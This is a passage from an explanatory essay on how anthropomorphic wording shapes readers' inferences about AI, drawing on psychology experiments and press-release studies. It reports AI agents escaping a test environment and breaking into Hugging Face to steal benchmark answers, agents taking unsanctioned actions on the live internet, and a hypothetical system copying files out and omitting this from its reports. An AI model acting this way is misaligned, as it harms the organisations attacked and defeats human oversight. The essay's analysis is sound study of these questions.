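Barrett and Keil also told the stories to 15 other students with God replaced by Uncomp, a fictional supercomputer built by the United Nations. These students first heard a technical description of it twice. Uncomp consists of microscopic disks that cover the whole earth and never move, has no central processor, and can do many things in many places at once. The students then took a short quiz about Uncomp, in which 14 answered every question correctly and the other missed one.

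Once the stories began, these students judged 82% of the plain facts correctly but only 49% of the statements that gave Uncomp human limits. Some remembered Uncomp moving, although they had just correctly answered that it could not. They had understood an accurate description of a machine but did not apply it a few minutes later. However, the description mentioned programs for ethics and emotions, so it did not present Uncomp as mindless.

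Reminders helped a little. Another 15 students spent ten minutes answering questions about their beliefs, such as whether God could prevent a flood, work on a crossword and listen to 1,000 people's prayers at the same time. They then got 47% of the statements about God right, compared with 39% among students who heard the stories first.

In a second experiment, 81 students had the printed stories in front of them and as much time as they wanted. The table shows their accuracy on statements about the main character as a percentage of their accuracy on plain facts, so 100% would mean they did equally well on both.

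| Main character | Preparation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Superman | None | 46% |
| God | An instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 56% |
| God | None | 62% |
| God | Rating specific properties, such as having no location | 77% |
| Three invented beings | Descriptions of the same properties, which students could consult throughout | 92% |

The general instruction did not help. Like the briefing's notice that words such as "wants" are shorthand, it told readers to avoid a human interpretation without saying which conclusions to avoid. The specific descriptions almost eliminated the error, perhaps because students could check each statement against them. But the descriptions may also have been easier to apply because the students had no earlier beliefs about the invented beings.

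Thirteen more students rewrote four of the stories in their own words. Half of the 52 versions gave God a human limit, while only two added a detail that made God's unlimited powers clearer. In a story about God listening to two birds when a jet lands nearby, one student wrote that the noise was so loud that God couldn't hear the birds. So students made these mistakes even without a list of misleading statements to prompt them.

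### How the stories invite the mistake

Westh (2011) argues in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts* that the stories themselves led students to think of God in human terms. The sentence about the boy begins, "Though God was answering another prayer in another part of the world". The word "though" implies that this makes the rescue surprising, which would be true only if God had to finish one task before starting the other. On this view, students who inferred that God answered the prayers one after the other had understood the sentence correctly.

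Barrett and Keil had anticipated part of this objection. If the wording were entirely responsible, students should have made as many errors about Uncomp as about God. On the adjusted measure, students scored 60% with Uncomp and 45% with God. But Westh points out that the Uncomp group had just studied a description and scored about as well as students who had just reflected on their beliefs about God (55%). The wording could therefore create a strong bias that preparation only partly overcomes.

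Westh suggests repeating the experiment with words like "though" removed. The type of text may also matter. According to research that Westh cites, the Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania describe their god as living among people in myths, but as the sky or the earth in hymns. Readers might similarly think of an AI system as a character in a news story and as a program in a technical manual, without changing their minds about what it is.

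"Hid its intentions" is a much stronger cue than "thought", because it explicitly attributes intentions to the system. An official who remembers that the system had a plan may be remembering the briefing accurately.

### Old intuitions and school science

People also make errors when judging single sentences, which the wording of a story cannot explain. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 students to judge 200 scientific statements as true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Half the statements agreed with intuition, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and half conflicted with it, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun".

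Across ten subject areas, students correctly judged an average of 84% of the statements that agreed with intuition and 63% of those that conflicted with it. They were less accurate on conflicting statements in every area, and reliably slower in eight of the ten. For statements about matter, such as one about whether air is composed of it, the conflict added about 0.4 seconds to an average response time of 3.2 seconds.

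In a larger version that Shtulman and Valcarcel published in 2012, 150 students took almost half a second longer on statements where science and intuition conflict, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) reports that the conflict appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts tested.

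The most accurate students were especially slow on conflicting statements, as Scientific American notes, whereas they would be expected to show the smallest delay if it came simply from having learned the counterintuitive facts less well. Shtulman and Harrington also compared 104 students with 48 older adults, who were 65 on average. The older adults were just as accurate, but conflicting statements slowed them down more. *Bundles of Contradiction* (Shtulman and Lombrozo, 2016) reports that the delay persisted among the ten science professors in the sample, who were more accurate than undergraduates but no faster.

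Kelemen, Rottman and Seston reported in 2013 that professional physical scientists also tended to accept false explanations based on purpose when they had to answer quickly, such as that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. Shtulman and Young (2024) point out in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that a physicist who studies string theory may think about moss no more often than anyone else. The study of science professors also asked questions far outside the participants' own fields. These results therefore don't show that an engineer who works with language models every day would fall back on a human-like account of them. Explanations based on purpose can also be correct for AI systems, unlike for moss, because developers build those systems for a purpose.

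Shtulman and Young tested whether reminders could reduce the conflict. In their first experiment, 100 students judged 480 statements, with a two-second pause before each. Some saw a scientific image in each pause, such as a diagram of the forces on an object. Their odds of answering correctly were about 1.6 times those of students who saw no images, but they didn't answer faster. The images helped about as much with statements that agreed with intuition as with those that contradicted it, so they may have made students more careful in general.

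In a second experiment, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either living things or matter, which also refuted common misconceptions. Accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the subject they studied rose from 81% to 92%. They also answered faster, but they sped up just as much in the subject they hadn't studied, so the tutorial helped them choose the right answer without making it come to mind any faster.

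### Suppression, retrieval or wording

These results fit three explanations, which could all be partly true. The suppression explanation is that people have stored both accounts, the old one comes to mind automatically, and they must hold it back each time. The retrieval explanation is that the old account comes to mind more easily because people have used it for longer, and with enough practice the new one would come first. Westh's explanation is that the wording of the text brings the old account to mind, and readers follow it.

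| Explanation | Under time pressure | After a delay | With repeated reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | More errors, and correct answers stay slow even without a deadline | The conflict remains | More correct answers, but no faster |
| Retrieval | More errors, most of which disappear when people have time | More errors as the new account fades | More correct answers, and faster ones |
| Wording | Little difference | Errors depend on the wording of the next text | Little help unless the reminder is stronger than the wording |

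Shtulman and Young's experiments suggest that people have trouble suppressing the wrong account rather than retrieving the right one, since reminders improved accuracy but not speed, though seven minutes of practice may be too little to make anyone faster. Research on Alzheimer's disease, which can weaken people's ability to suppress a response, is also consistent with this explanation. In one study that Shtulman and Lombrozo describe, patients were more likely than healthy older adults to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals have water, even with no time pressure. In another study, people who correctly judged that large and small balls fall at the same rate still showed more activity in a brain area associated with detecting conflict. Shtulman and Lombrozo consider the Alzheimer's research some of the most direct evidence that intuitive theories survive, but acknowledge that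 differences in speed and accuracy are only indirect evidence because they could have other causes.

Barrett and Keil's second experiment supports Westh, because students with unlimited time and the text in front of them still made many errors. But it does not rule out an effect of time pressure. Students who had heard the stories and answered quickly scored 45% on the adjusted measure, and those who read them at their own pace scored 62%. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but each group had only about 15 people.

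The evidence on delay is the weakest. The older adults in Shtulman and Harrington's study had learned most of the science decades earlier and still showed the conflict, which fits suppression. None of the story experiments retested people after a delay.

Suppression and wording could easily work together. If people store both accounts, the words on the page may determine which one they use. In the briefing, "hid" suggests a person with a secret, and no nearby words suggest text prediction. If so, changing "hid" to "left out" would help more than repeating the opening caveat.

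### When an AI makes the joke

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, tested whether people use what they know about AI while reading. If people ignored that knowledge, they would respond to a remark the same way whether they thought it came from a person or a machine. The researchers used irony because a reader who recognises it has to decide that the speaker meant something other than what they said.

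Fifty-nine Mandarin speakers read short written dialogues. In one, somebody says, "I ate fried chicken all day today", and receives the reply, "You ate so healthily!" About half of the participants believed that the replies came from another person, and the rest believed that they came from an AI companion. Everyone later classified the replies that didn't match what came before. The percentages here are shares of all the ironic dialogues each group read:

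| How participants classified the reply | From a person | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 70% | 55% |
| Misunderstanding | 15% | 39% |

Participants therefore used what they believed about the speaker, but they still took more than half of the AI's replies as deliberate irony. Rao and colleagues call this a partial intentional stance.

Scalp electrodes recorded a stronger response to ironic replies than to literal ones. This extra response was smaller when the reply came from an AI, and the difference appeared within a third of a second of the key word. Rao and colleagues interpret the smaller response as a sign that people attributed less intention to the AI. But the extra response was also smaller among people who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy, which the researchers interpret as a sign of easier comprehension. The brain recordings alone can't show which interpretation is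 right. The study was small and not preregistered, and it tested a label, not an explanation of how language models work.

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) cites two surveys in which most participants attributed consciousness to ChatGPT. One of them, by Colombatto and Fleming, included people who saw only some possibility that it was conscious. They also found a link between these attributions and frequent use, but this is weak evidence about technical knowledge, since someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works.

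Even a survey of programmers would be hard to interpret. A programmer might call a model conscious because an intuitive idea has overridden what they know, an example of coexistence. Or they might have concluded, as Kyle Fish argued, that training a model to predict text doesn't rule out consciousness. Reminding them how the model works would not change that considered opinion.

### Convenient language or real inference?

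One objection is that the experiments measure how people talk rather than what they believe. Someone who says a system "hid" a file may be no more confused than someone who says the sun "rises".

Peters distinguishes practical commitment to a claim, which is a readiness to say it, from epistemic commitment, which is treating it as true when reasoning and making decisions. The company that sells the companion chatbot Replika describes it as an "empathetic friend", but one of its help pages says that it is not a sentient being. Peters calls this "strategic pretence", which means making a claim for its benefits without relying on it in one's own thinking. Other people may say that a chatbot is conscious because they think the researchers running a survey expect that answer, because they enjoy imagining it, or because they believe it. All of them would give the same answer to a direct question,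 and Peters notes that research on whether people attribute consciousness to AI has so far relied on such questions.

The objection is right about some of Barrett and Keil's results. In one story, a woman prays aloud and God responds. Barrett and Keil counted students as giving God human senses if they agreed that "God heard the woman's prayer and helped her," although many people would consider this an ordinary paraphrase. Another student commented that, according to the story about the boy, God has to take prayers one by one. The student was describing the story rather than stating a personal belief. The objection is less convincing for students who remembered Uncomp moving, since they added an event that the description ruled out.

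To separate speech from inference, researchers need a question on which the two lead to different answers. It should also have a definite right answer, which "Does the system have intentions?" does not. Suppose officials read that the department runs a separate copy of the system in each office, that every copy has been copying files to an outside server, and that the copies share no memory. They then read that staff in the finance office told their copy to stop, and that it did. The researchers could compare four measures:

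| Measure | An official who is only using convenient language | An official who is reasoning as if about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what happened | "It learned its lesson" | "It learned its lesson" |
| Did the text say that the system now knew not to copy files in any office? | No | Yes |
| Will the copy in the personnel office send files out tomorrow? | Probably | Probably not |
| Which offices still need to act? | All except finance | None |

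The descriptions are identical, so counting human-like words would not tell the two officials apart. Answers to the recall question could still reflect what an official thought the writer meant, as Westh argues about the stories. The prediction and the decision are better tests, because officials have to say what they expect the system to do. The researchers could also give some officials a version in which the finance copy "stopped sending files after a new instruction", to see how many wrong predictions came from the wording.

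## Is the human-like description always a mistake?

A human-like description of an AI system can be right. An official who reads that the system "wants" to copy files may expect it to look for another route when something blocks the first one. If the system does this, an official who drops that expectation because of a disclaimer is worse informed.

Whether a human-like description is a mistake depends on what a reader concludes from it. Tests of behaviour can show that a system pursues a goal. They seldom show that it has a human motive, and they provide almost no evidence about feelings. Legal responsibility is a separate question. In the dispute over Patel's essay, people on both sides often failed to distinguish these conclusions.

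### The "plain English" essay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI and independent investigators published reports on the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026), published three days later, retells the events for non-specialists.

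Patel called groups of agents "civilizations". Agents in the essay "became giddy with excitement", "desperately wanted" things and "died trying". He compared two agents, which coordinated the others, to Philip II of Macedon and Alexander the Great.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, objected in a post the next day. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints part of it. Seth wrote that the agents are software, experience nothing, and follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". He feared that Patel's wording would distract people from OpenAI's lax testing, lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

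In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the economist Christian Catalini argued that AI companies are in a race, and that anything that slows them down, including security, works against their strongest incentive. Someone who thinks the agents wanted to escape will look for the cause in the agents rather than in the companies' incentives.

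The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that the word "civilization" makes readers imagine motives and a society before anyone has established that they exist. She pointed out that a scientist could describe a viral infection just as dramatically, since it also involves complex interactions and coordination.

Patel defended his wording in an addendum written after the criticism. He wrote that he would not hesitate to call an alien species a civilization if it behaved this way, and that the agents called themselves a "collective". Gizmodo quotes him as saying that such behaviour is "impossible to make sense of" without concepts such as intention and motivation. Olson quotes him as saying "difficult" instead of "impossible", which is easier to defend.

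One weakness of the comparison with aliens is that the agents learned the word "collective" from human writing, whereas aliens who had never met us would have developed the idea themselves. The agents' use of the word is therefore poor evidence that they formed anything like a human society. Their coordination is better evidence, because investigators can check it against records of what the agents did.

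The addendum's argument also covers only some of the language the critics attacked. Even if nobody could follow the events without the concept of intention, that would not justify "giddy" or "died". Seth made the opposite mistake by rejecting "assume", "want" and "figure out" along with "giddy". A chess program can want to protect its king, in Dennett's sense, without feeling anything.

*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), a survey of the debate for Nosian Magazine, found that people's employers did not predict their views. The writer Jon Stokes had suggested that Google's staff see AI as a normal technology while Anthropic's humanise it. But at Google DeepMind, Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop words like "self-sacrificing", while Henry Shevlin warned of the dangers of too little anthropomorphism. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman called AI a tool, while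 a researcher who posts as "roon" recommended picturing "guys living in computers". Hurley found more agreement at Anthropic. Her survey covers prominent posts, so it can't show how common each view is.

### What the critics get right

The critics' best argument about the evidence is that it has a simpler explanation. According to Olson, OpenAI's investigation pointed to extreme persistence on difficult tasks, unauthorised communication and "reward hacking", which means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. None of these requires loyalty or a fear of death. Patel relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, including one containing the words "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice". A model trained on human writing could produce those words whether or not anything inside it resembled an emotion.

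However, "persistence" and "reward hacking" are not purely mechanical descriptions. A persistent system is one that keeps working towards something. Even the investigators used mental terms. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of them for Planned Obsolescence, describes their subject as the agents' "behavior and motivations". OpenAI's explanation is a good reason to drop "giddy", but it still depends on the idea of a goal.

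The critics can support their point about blame with how people described the incident before Patel wrote about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reported that OpenAI said two of its models were responsible. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel, interviewed for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, took "going rogue" to mean that the model, not the company, was to blame. Yet OpenAI's own report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

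The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) answers in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that if overenthusiastic interns had broken into Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without denying that the interns had minds. He is right that the company's responsibility does not depend on whether the agents are human-like. But the critics worry about what readers will infer, which is an empirical question, and the experiments on blame described earlier give that worry modest support at most.

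The concern about moral standing is that people might grant a product protection because of how its makers and admirers write about it. *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth* (Troy, 2026) notes that the "constitution" Anthropic uses to train its Claude models allows for the possibility of consciousness. If people came to think of switching off a program as killing it, they might hesitate to stop one that was doing damage. This risk is a good reason not to write that agents "died" without evidence that they could, but it is not evidence that they have no experiences, since a belief can have bad consequences and still be true.

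In the New York Times essay *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, Leif Weatherby (2026) differs from Seth on when human-like description is a mistake. He accepts that people can say "you" to a chatbot, or say that a dog loves them, without being misled. He worries about a way of thinking that begins in AI research and spreads to headlines and policy. His example is Anthropic researchers who compared their models to Edmund in *King Lear*, who decides to become as base as people say he is. They believed a model that learns to cheat in one area may take on the identity of a wrongdoer and misbehave more widely.

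The comparison to Edmund is dramatic, but researchers can test the hypothesis. They could train one copy of a model on tasks that reward cheating and another on tasks that don't, then compare how the copies behave on unrelated tasks. If the first misbehaved more, regulators would need to know. The result wouldn't depend on the comparison to Edmund, and it wouldn't show that the model had decided to be wicked.

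### Replacing the words

Some critics would avoid human-like words altogether instead of adding a disclaimer to them. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and offer substitutes for common terms:

| Usual term | Bender and Inie's replacement |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
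| The model shows bias | The model reflects bias |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
| Goal | Success condition |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

They offer no substitutes for words about emotion because they think the only accurate way to describe a computer's emotional states is to repeat that it has none. They also point out less obvious cases, such as saying that a program "struggles" or that a user had to "coax" an answer out of it.

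Replacing a human-like word has a clear advantage over adding a disclaimer, because readers don't have to remember to reinterpret the word. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, makes a related case for changing how systems present themselves instead of educating users. She proposes that human brains learned to treat fluent, responsive communication as a sign of a living agent, so people will respond to those signals whatever they believe about the system. This is a hypothesis, and its strong form conflicts with Rao and colleagues' irony experiment, in which people interpreted the same replies differently when they believed an AI had written them. But the signals could still matter more than beliefs without overriding them completely.

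"The students used ChatGPT" is as clear as the original and identifies who acted, but some of the other replacements lose information. "Success condition" is not a good substitute for "goal", because it describes the test that developers set, not the outcome that a system works towards. The two differ in reward hacking, when a system satisfies the test without doing what the test was for, and in everyday use, where there may be no test at all. In the rewritten government briefing, an automatic check had penalised copying in some practice tasks, but the department needs to know what the system does when no check is running.

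Another problem with the substitute for "AI agent" is that it expresses disapproval as well as describing the software. Bender and Inie like it partly because it makes a "suitably gross acronym". Readers may also fail to recognise AI under the new name, as happened in Inie and colleagues' product experiment.

Writers can often replace a human-like description without new vocabulary. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, the engineer Vivek Haldar shares Seth's dislike of Patel's style and prefers the dry style of an air-crash report. In that style, "hid its intentions" becomes "left the copying out of its reports", which is easy to understand and describes exactly what the laboratory observed.

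### What the defenders get right

Goedecke's main argument is that treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour better than treating them as "stochastic parrots", or programs that merely recombine their training text. His examples include social behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, where agents divided into planners and executors, worked on tasks that benefited only the group, and let others persuade them to sacrifice themselves. Some argued or refused to cooperate. He argues that thinking of the agents as broadly human-like can explain all of these behaviours, each of which would need a new explanation if we thought of them as ordinary programs.

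But explaining everything afterwards doesn't show that the human comparison could have predicted it. Humans sometimes sacrifice themselves for a group and sometimes refuse, so the comparison would have seemed to succeed whichever the agents had done. A fair test would have some people forecast an agent's behaviour in a new situation using a human comparison and others using details of its training, and then score the forecasts. Goedecke mentions a 2009 essay that arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents, but one success is weak evidence without a count of failed predictions.

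He also concedes, in a footnote, that someone who expects a program trained on human writing to act like a human has already accepted his view. That person could have made the prediction from facts about training alone. So a mechanistic account and a human-like one can be compatible, provided that the mechanistic account includes what the system learned as well as that it predicts text.

Kolen Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human words to predict what a system will do, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats the system as human in every respect. The strong kind can make people less worried than they should be. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark they were taking. Someone might not expect this from an AI,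 reasoning that no human would go to such lengths for a stupid test.

Human comparisons can also lead researchers to choose the wrong methods. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) suggests structured input formats as an alternative to conversational prompts, which feel natural to people but may not get the best performance from a model.

Defenders also think that denying any resemblance to humans makes people complacent. Shevlin wrote that people who see these systems only as tools will think them "far more inert, passive, and dumb than they really are". The Platformer column describes readers who dismissed the incident because the models had no intent or had merely absorbed stories about hackers. The column replies that a company under attack has little reason to care where the attacker got the idea. It also argues that OpenAI could be responsible for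 its models without fully controlling them, a possibility both sides tended to overlook.

These examples show that some people reason this way, but not that the word "tool" causes it. Someone who already thinks AI companies exaggerate may prefer the word for that reason. If anything, Chen and colleagues' machine video made viewers less complacent about contradictory answers, but a person might distrust a program's factual claims and still assume it will never act without being told to.

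*Do we have to train AI as a creature* reports alignment researcher David Dalrymple's argument that training models to present themselves as tools without internal states trains them to lie. The argument depends on the models having such states, which Dalrymple infers from their intelligence. If they don't, the self-description is accurate. Either way, a chatbot's statement that it is only a tool provides little evidence about what it is, because its developers trained it to say so.

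### From "it predicts text" to "it has no goals"

Many arguments against human-like wording take the same step. One reader told Platformer's columnist that there is no intent in "the statistical generation of goal seeking behavior", and that the only intent comes from the prompt. Spelled out, the argument has two premises:

1. The system works by repeatedly predicting the next token.
2. Nothing that works in this way can have goals.

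The conclusion follows if both are true, but a mechanistic disclaimer supports only the first. The second is a claim about what goals are. It is false on Dennett's view, because a thing can be both a text predictor from the design stance and a goal-seeker from the intentional stance. Someone who rejects Dennett's view and insists that a real goal requires consciousness would still need another word for a system that keeps working towards an outcome, and the department would have just as much reason to worry about that system.

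Seth's comparison with water makes the step look safer than it is. "Agents do what their code tells them to do" could mean that everything an agent does results from computation, which is true but rules out no behaviour. It could also mean that programmers specified the behaviour, which is false for a trained network. OpenAI's developers wrote the training procedure, but nobody there wrote instructions to attack Hugging Face. The trained weights produced that behaviour without the developers asking for it.

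Water also differs from a goal-directed system in how it responds to an obstacle. If a wall blocks its way down a slope, it collects behind the wall, even when a short climb would lead to a much lower valley. A chess program will give up its queen, making its position worse for the moment, to win a few moves later. An experimenter can test for the same pattern in an agent, without deciding whether the agent is conscious, by blocking its usual route and leaving open another that takes more effort at first.

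A fact that is true of every system in a group cannot help anyone tell those systems apart. Imagine 100 agents built on language models, of which 30 look for another route when blocked and 70 stop. All 100 predict text. If T stands for "predicts text" and G for "looks for another route", then

P(G given T) = P(T given G) × P(G) ÷ P(T) = 1 × 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3

An official who learns that one of these agents predicts text should still think there is a 30% chance that it will look for another route. The disclaimer would be informative only if the official had been unsure whether the system was this kind of agent or something different, such as a spell-checker.

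Real models differ in this way too. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took action on the live internet that nobody had approved, against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of runs for each model, so we can't calculate each model's rate from these figures. But "it predicts text" was true of every model in the test, so nobody could have used that description to decide which ones to watch. The institute's term for the actions, "unsanctioned", is also useful because it means that nobody had authorised them, without suggesting a motive.

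The mechanism still matters because it suggests what to test. If a system responds closely to the wording of its input, a small change in a prompt might make an apparent goal disappear. If an agent looks for another route under one set of instructions but stops when given the same instructions in different words, its goal is much less stable than the word "wants" implies.

Writers can also be wrong about where a system's goal came from. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, describes AI systems as agents that act on what the people prompting them want, which those people never specify completely. On that account, a system might pursue a goal that a person gave it, but by means the person would have forbidden if they had thought of them. This would still be goal-directed behaviour, and a disclaimer that denied it would hide the risk.

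### Sorting the briefing's inferences

An official who reads that "the model realised it was being tested and hid its intentions" could draw several conclusions, and a disclaimer should distinguish among them.

| Conclusion | Evidence that bears on it | What a disclaimer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour: "It will try another way if we block this one." | Tests that block a route, change the wording or remove the reason for copying | Allow it as far as the tests support it |
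| Human motive: "It resented being watched." | Tests of predictions that follow from resentment but not from simpler explanations | Block it unless such tests exist |
| Felt experience: "It was afraid of being caught." | Theories of consciousness and how well they apply to AI | Mark it uncertain |
| Legal responsibility: "The system did it, so the supplier is not liable." | The law, the contract, and what people knew and did | Block it |

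At least two goals fit the copying that the laboratory observed. The system may work towards getting files onto the outside server, or towards finishing its tasks quickly, with copying as the fastest method. The laboratory could test this by making the department's own servers faster and seeing whether the copying stopped. If it did, the department could solve much of the problem with better equipment; otherwise, a faster server would be a waste of money.

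"Hid" suggests the further goal of misleading the supervisor. The laboratory could check whether the reports omitted harmless steps as often as forbidden ones. If they did, a tendency to write short reports would be enough to explain why they left out the copying. Concealment would be a better explanation if the reports described harmless steps in detail and omitted only the forbidden ones. The briefing includes no such comparison, so its disclaimer should let officials expect more copying but describe the plan to mislead as uncertain.

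Describing a system as resentful creates expectations about its other behavior. A resentful employee might work less carefully after a reprimand, or treat a critical manager worse than a friendly one. If the system did neither, "resented" would add nothing useful to a description of the copying. Mentions of resentment in its chain of thought would not be enough to justify the word, for the same reason that the agents' talk of sacrifice was not enough.

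Researchers may look for a motive inside the network instead. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) object that this kind of research tends to treat abstractions and statistical artefacts as real things. Their warning applies most clearly when researchers find a pattern of activity and simply name it "resentment". The Othello experiment went further by showing that altering the model's representation of the board changed its moves. Similar evidence could show that an internal state causes the copying, but showing that the state resembles the human motive would take further tests.

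The file-copying tests can't show whether the system felt afraid, because a system with no experiences could have behaved the same way. Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, which would make a conscious chatbot improbable. Goedecke replies that nobody knows whether conscious artificial minds are possible, and that Seth's arguments give reasons for doubt but don't justify calling AI sentience "vanishingly unlikely". Seth is more confident in the post about Patel, which says that the agents "do not experience anything".

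"Uncertain" doesn't have to mean 50-50, and a writer could report the much lower estimates from the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier. The writer should also explain in the disclaimer that the laboratory didn't test for feelings, so that officials don't treat the copying as new evidence that the system has feelings.

Some writers deny that AI systems have experiences but still describe them in human-like words. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, wrote in 2024 that he was "speaking metaphorically" when he said that an AI thinks or feels (quoted in Willison, 2025). He denied that current systems had consciousness or emotions, but argued that working with AI is easiest if you think of it "like an alien person". The Gizmodo reporter likewise used "groupthink" and "altruism" for the OpenAI agents, while repeatedly telling readers that such words do not imply consciousness.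 Both disclaimers address felt experience, but a reader can't tell from either whether "altruism" is a tested claim about goals, a guess about motives or just a vivid phrase.

To decide who is legally responsible, a court would need to know which law applies, what the contract required and what the people involved did. The system's behaviour is part of the evidence, but calling it a "decision" doesn't transfer anyone's duties to the software. The disclaimer should therefore keep readers from concluding that the supplier is not liable because "the system did it", without asserting that the supplier is liable. The briefing should also report who gave the system access to the files, who was meant to monitor it, and whether the supplier already knew about the copying.

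## What happens to caveats on the way to the public and policymakers?

Most people learn about an AI finding from a headline, a news story or a colleague's summary, and whoever writes it decides whether to keep the original caveats. Researchers have measured this in health news, where only about one story in five included a caveat about cause and effect when the press release had one. Cautious wording in the claim itself reached readers more often. No study covered here repeated these measurements for AI news, and none of the experiments with legislators tested a disclaimer about AI.

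### Where exaggeration enters health news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original journal articles and 668 related news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the article's, causal claims stronger than the article's when a study had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations.

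| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated press release | News that exaggerated after other press releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When causal claims were exaggerated in a press release, they were also exaggerated in 81% of the news stories, compared with 18% for other press releases. The odds of exaggeration were about 20 times as high. Journalists added some exaggeration, but most of the exaggeration was already in the universities' press releases.

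The study was observational, so the topic itself may have led both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. It also measured exaggeration against the journal article, so it did not count any in the article itself. This matters for AI because a laboratory's own account may contain the human-like wording, and a journalist who repeats "deliberate strategic reasoning" from a company's post would not be counted as exaggerating.

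Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more news coverage. They led to news about seven percentage points more often in each of the three categories, but chance could explain all three differences. For advice, the margin of error ran from 6 points less coverage to 21 points more, so a real advantage is possible. Caveats were rare in press releases, and those with a caveat about a causal claim were, if anything, covered more often than those without one (69% against 51%).

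### A trial of caveats and cautious claims

In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues suggested changes to 312 press releases that nine British press offices gave them before publication. They randomly chose which changes to suggest for each release. One was to match the headline and main claims to the evidence, for example by writing that wine "may increase" cancer risk when a study had found only a correlation. Another was to add a sentence saying whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases received both suggestions, and a control group received only an irrelevant synonym swap. The press offices could refuse any suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

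In the randomised comparison, 15% of stories included a statement about cause and effect when the researchers had suggested one, compared with 10% when they had not. That difference could be due to chance. The comparison was also a weak test, because press offices rejected about 40% of the suggested statements and had already included their own in some control press releases.

Adams and colleagues therefore also grouped the press releases by what they finally contained. Even when the press release included a caveat about cause and effect, only 20% of news stories did too. When it didn't, under 1% of stories had one. This comparison isn't randomised, and press offices that accept a caveat may differ from those that don't. But journalists write from press releases, so the caveats in the stories plausibly came from there.

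News stories about observational studies were more likely to make a cautious main claim when the press release did (64%, compared with 34% when it did not). The same was true of headlines (56%, compared with 23%). These figures come from the non-randomised comparison, but cautious headlines also became slightly more common in the randomised one (56% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52%).

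The difference would grow if someone then retold the news story, for instance in a memo to a minister. Suppose the second retelling works like the first:

- cautious claim: 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.34 = 53%
- separate caveat: 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 5%

The second part of each sum covers writers who add caution that their source lacked. Nobody measured the second step, so these figures are only an illustration. They add to the case for writing "left the copying out of its reports" in the government briefing instead of "hid its intentions", because the plainer phrase has no separate caveat that a later writer could drop.

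Writers may worry that caution will get them less attention. In the randomised comparison, 53% of press releases for which the researchers had suggested a statement about cause and effect received coverage, against 56% of the others, a difference compatible with little or no loss. For cautious claims, 55% of releases in both groups received coverage. Adams and colleagues also describe research by Bott and colleagues in which caveats made readers think scientists were less confident but did not make the stories less interesting.

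Press offices can also change their habits without a formal rule. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found less overstatement after the 2014 study than before it, though the timing alone does not show that the study caused the drop.

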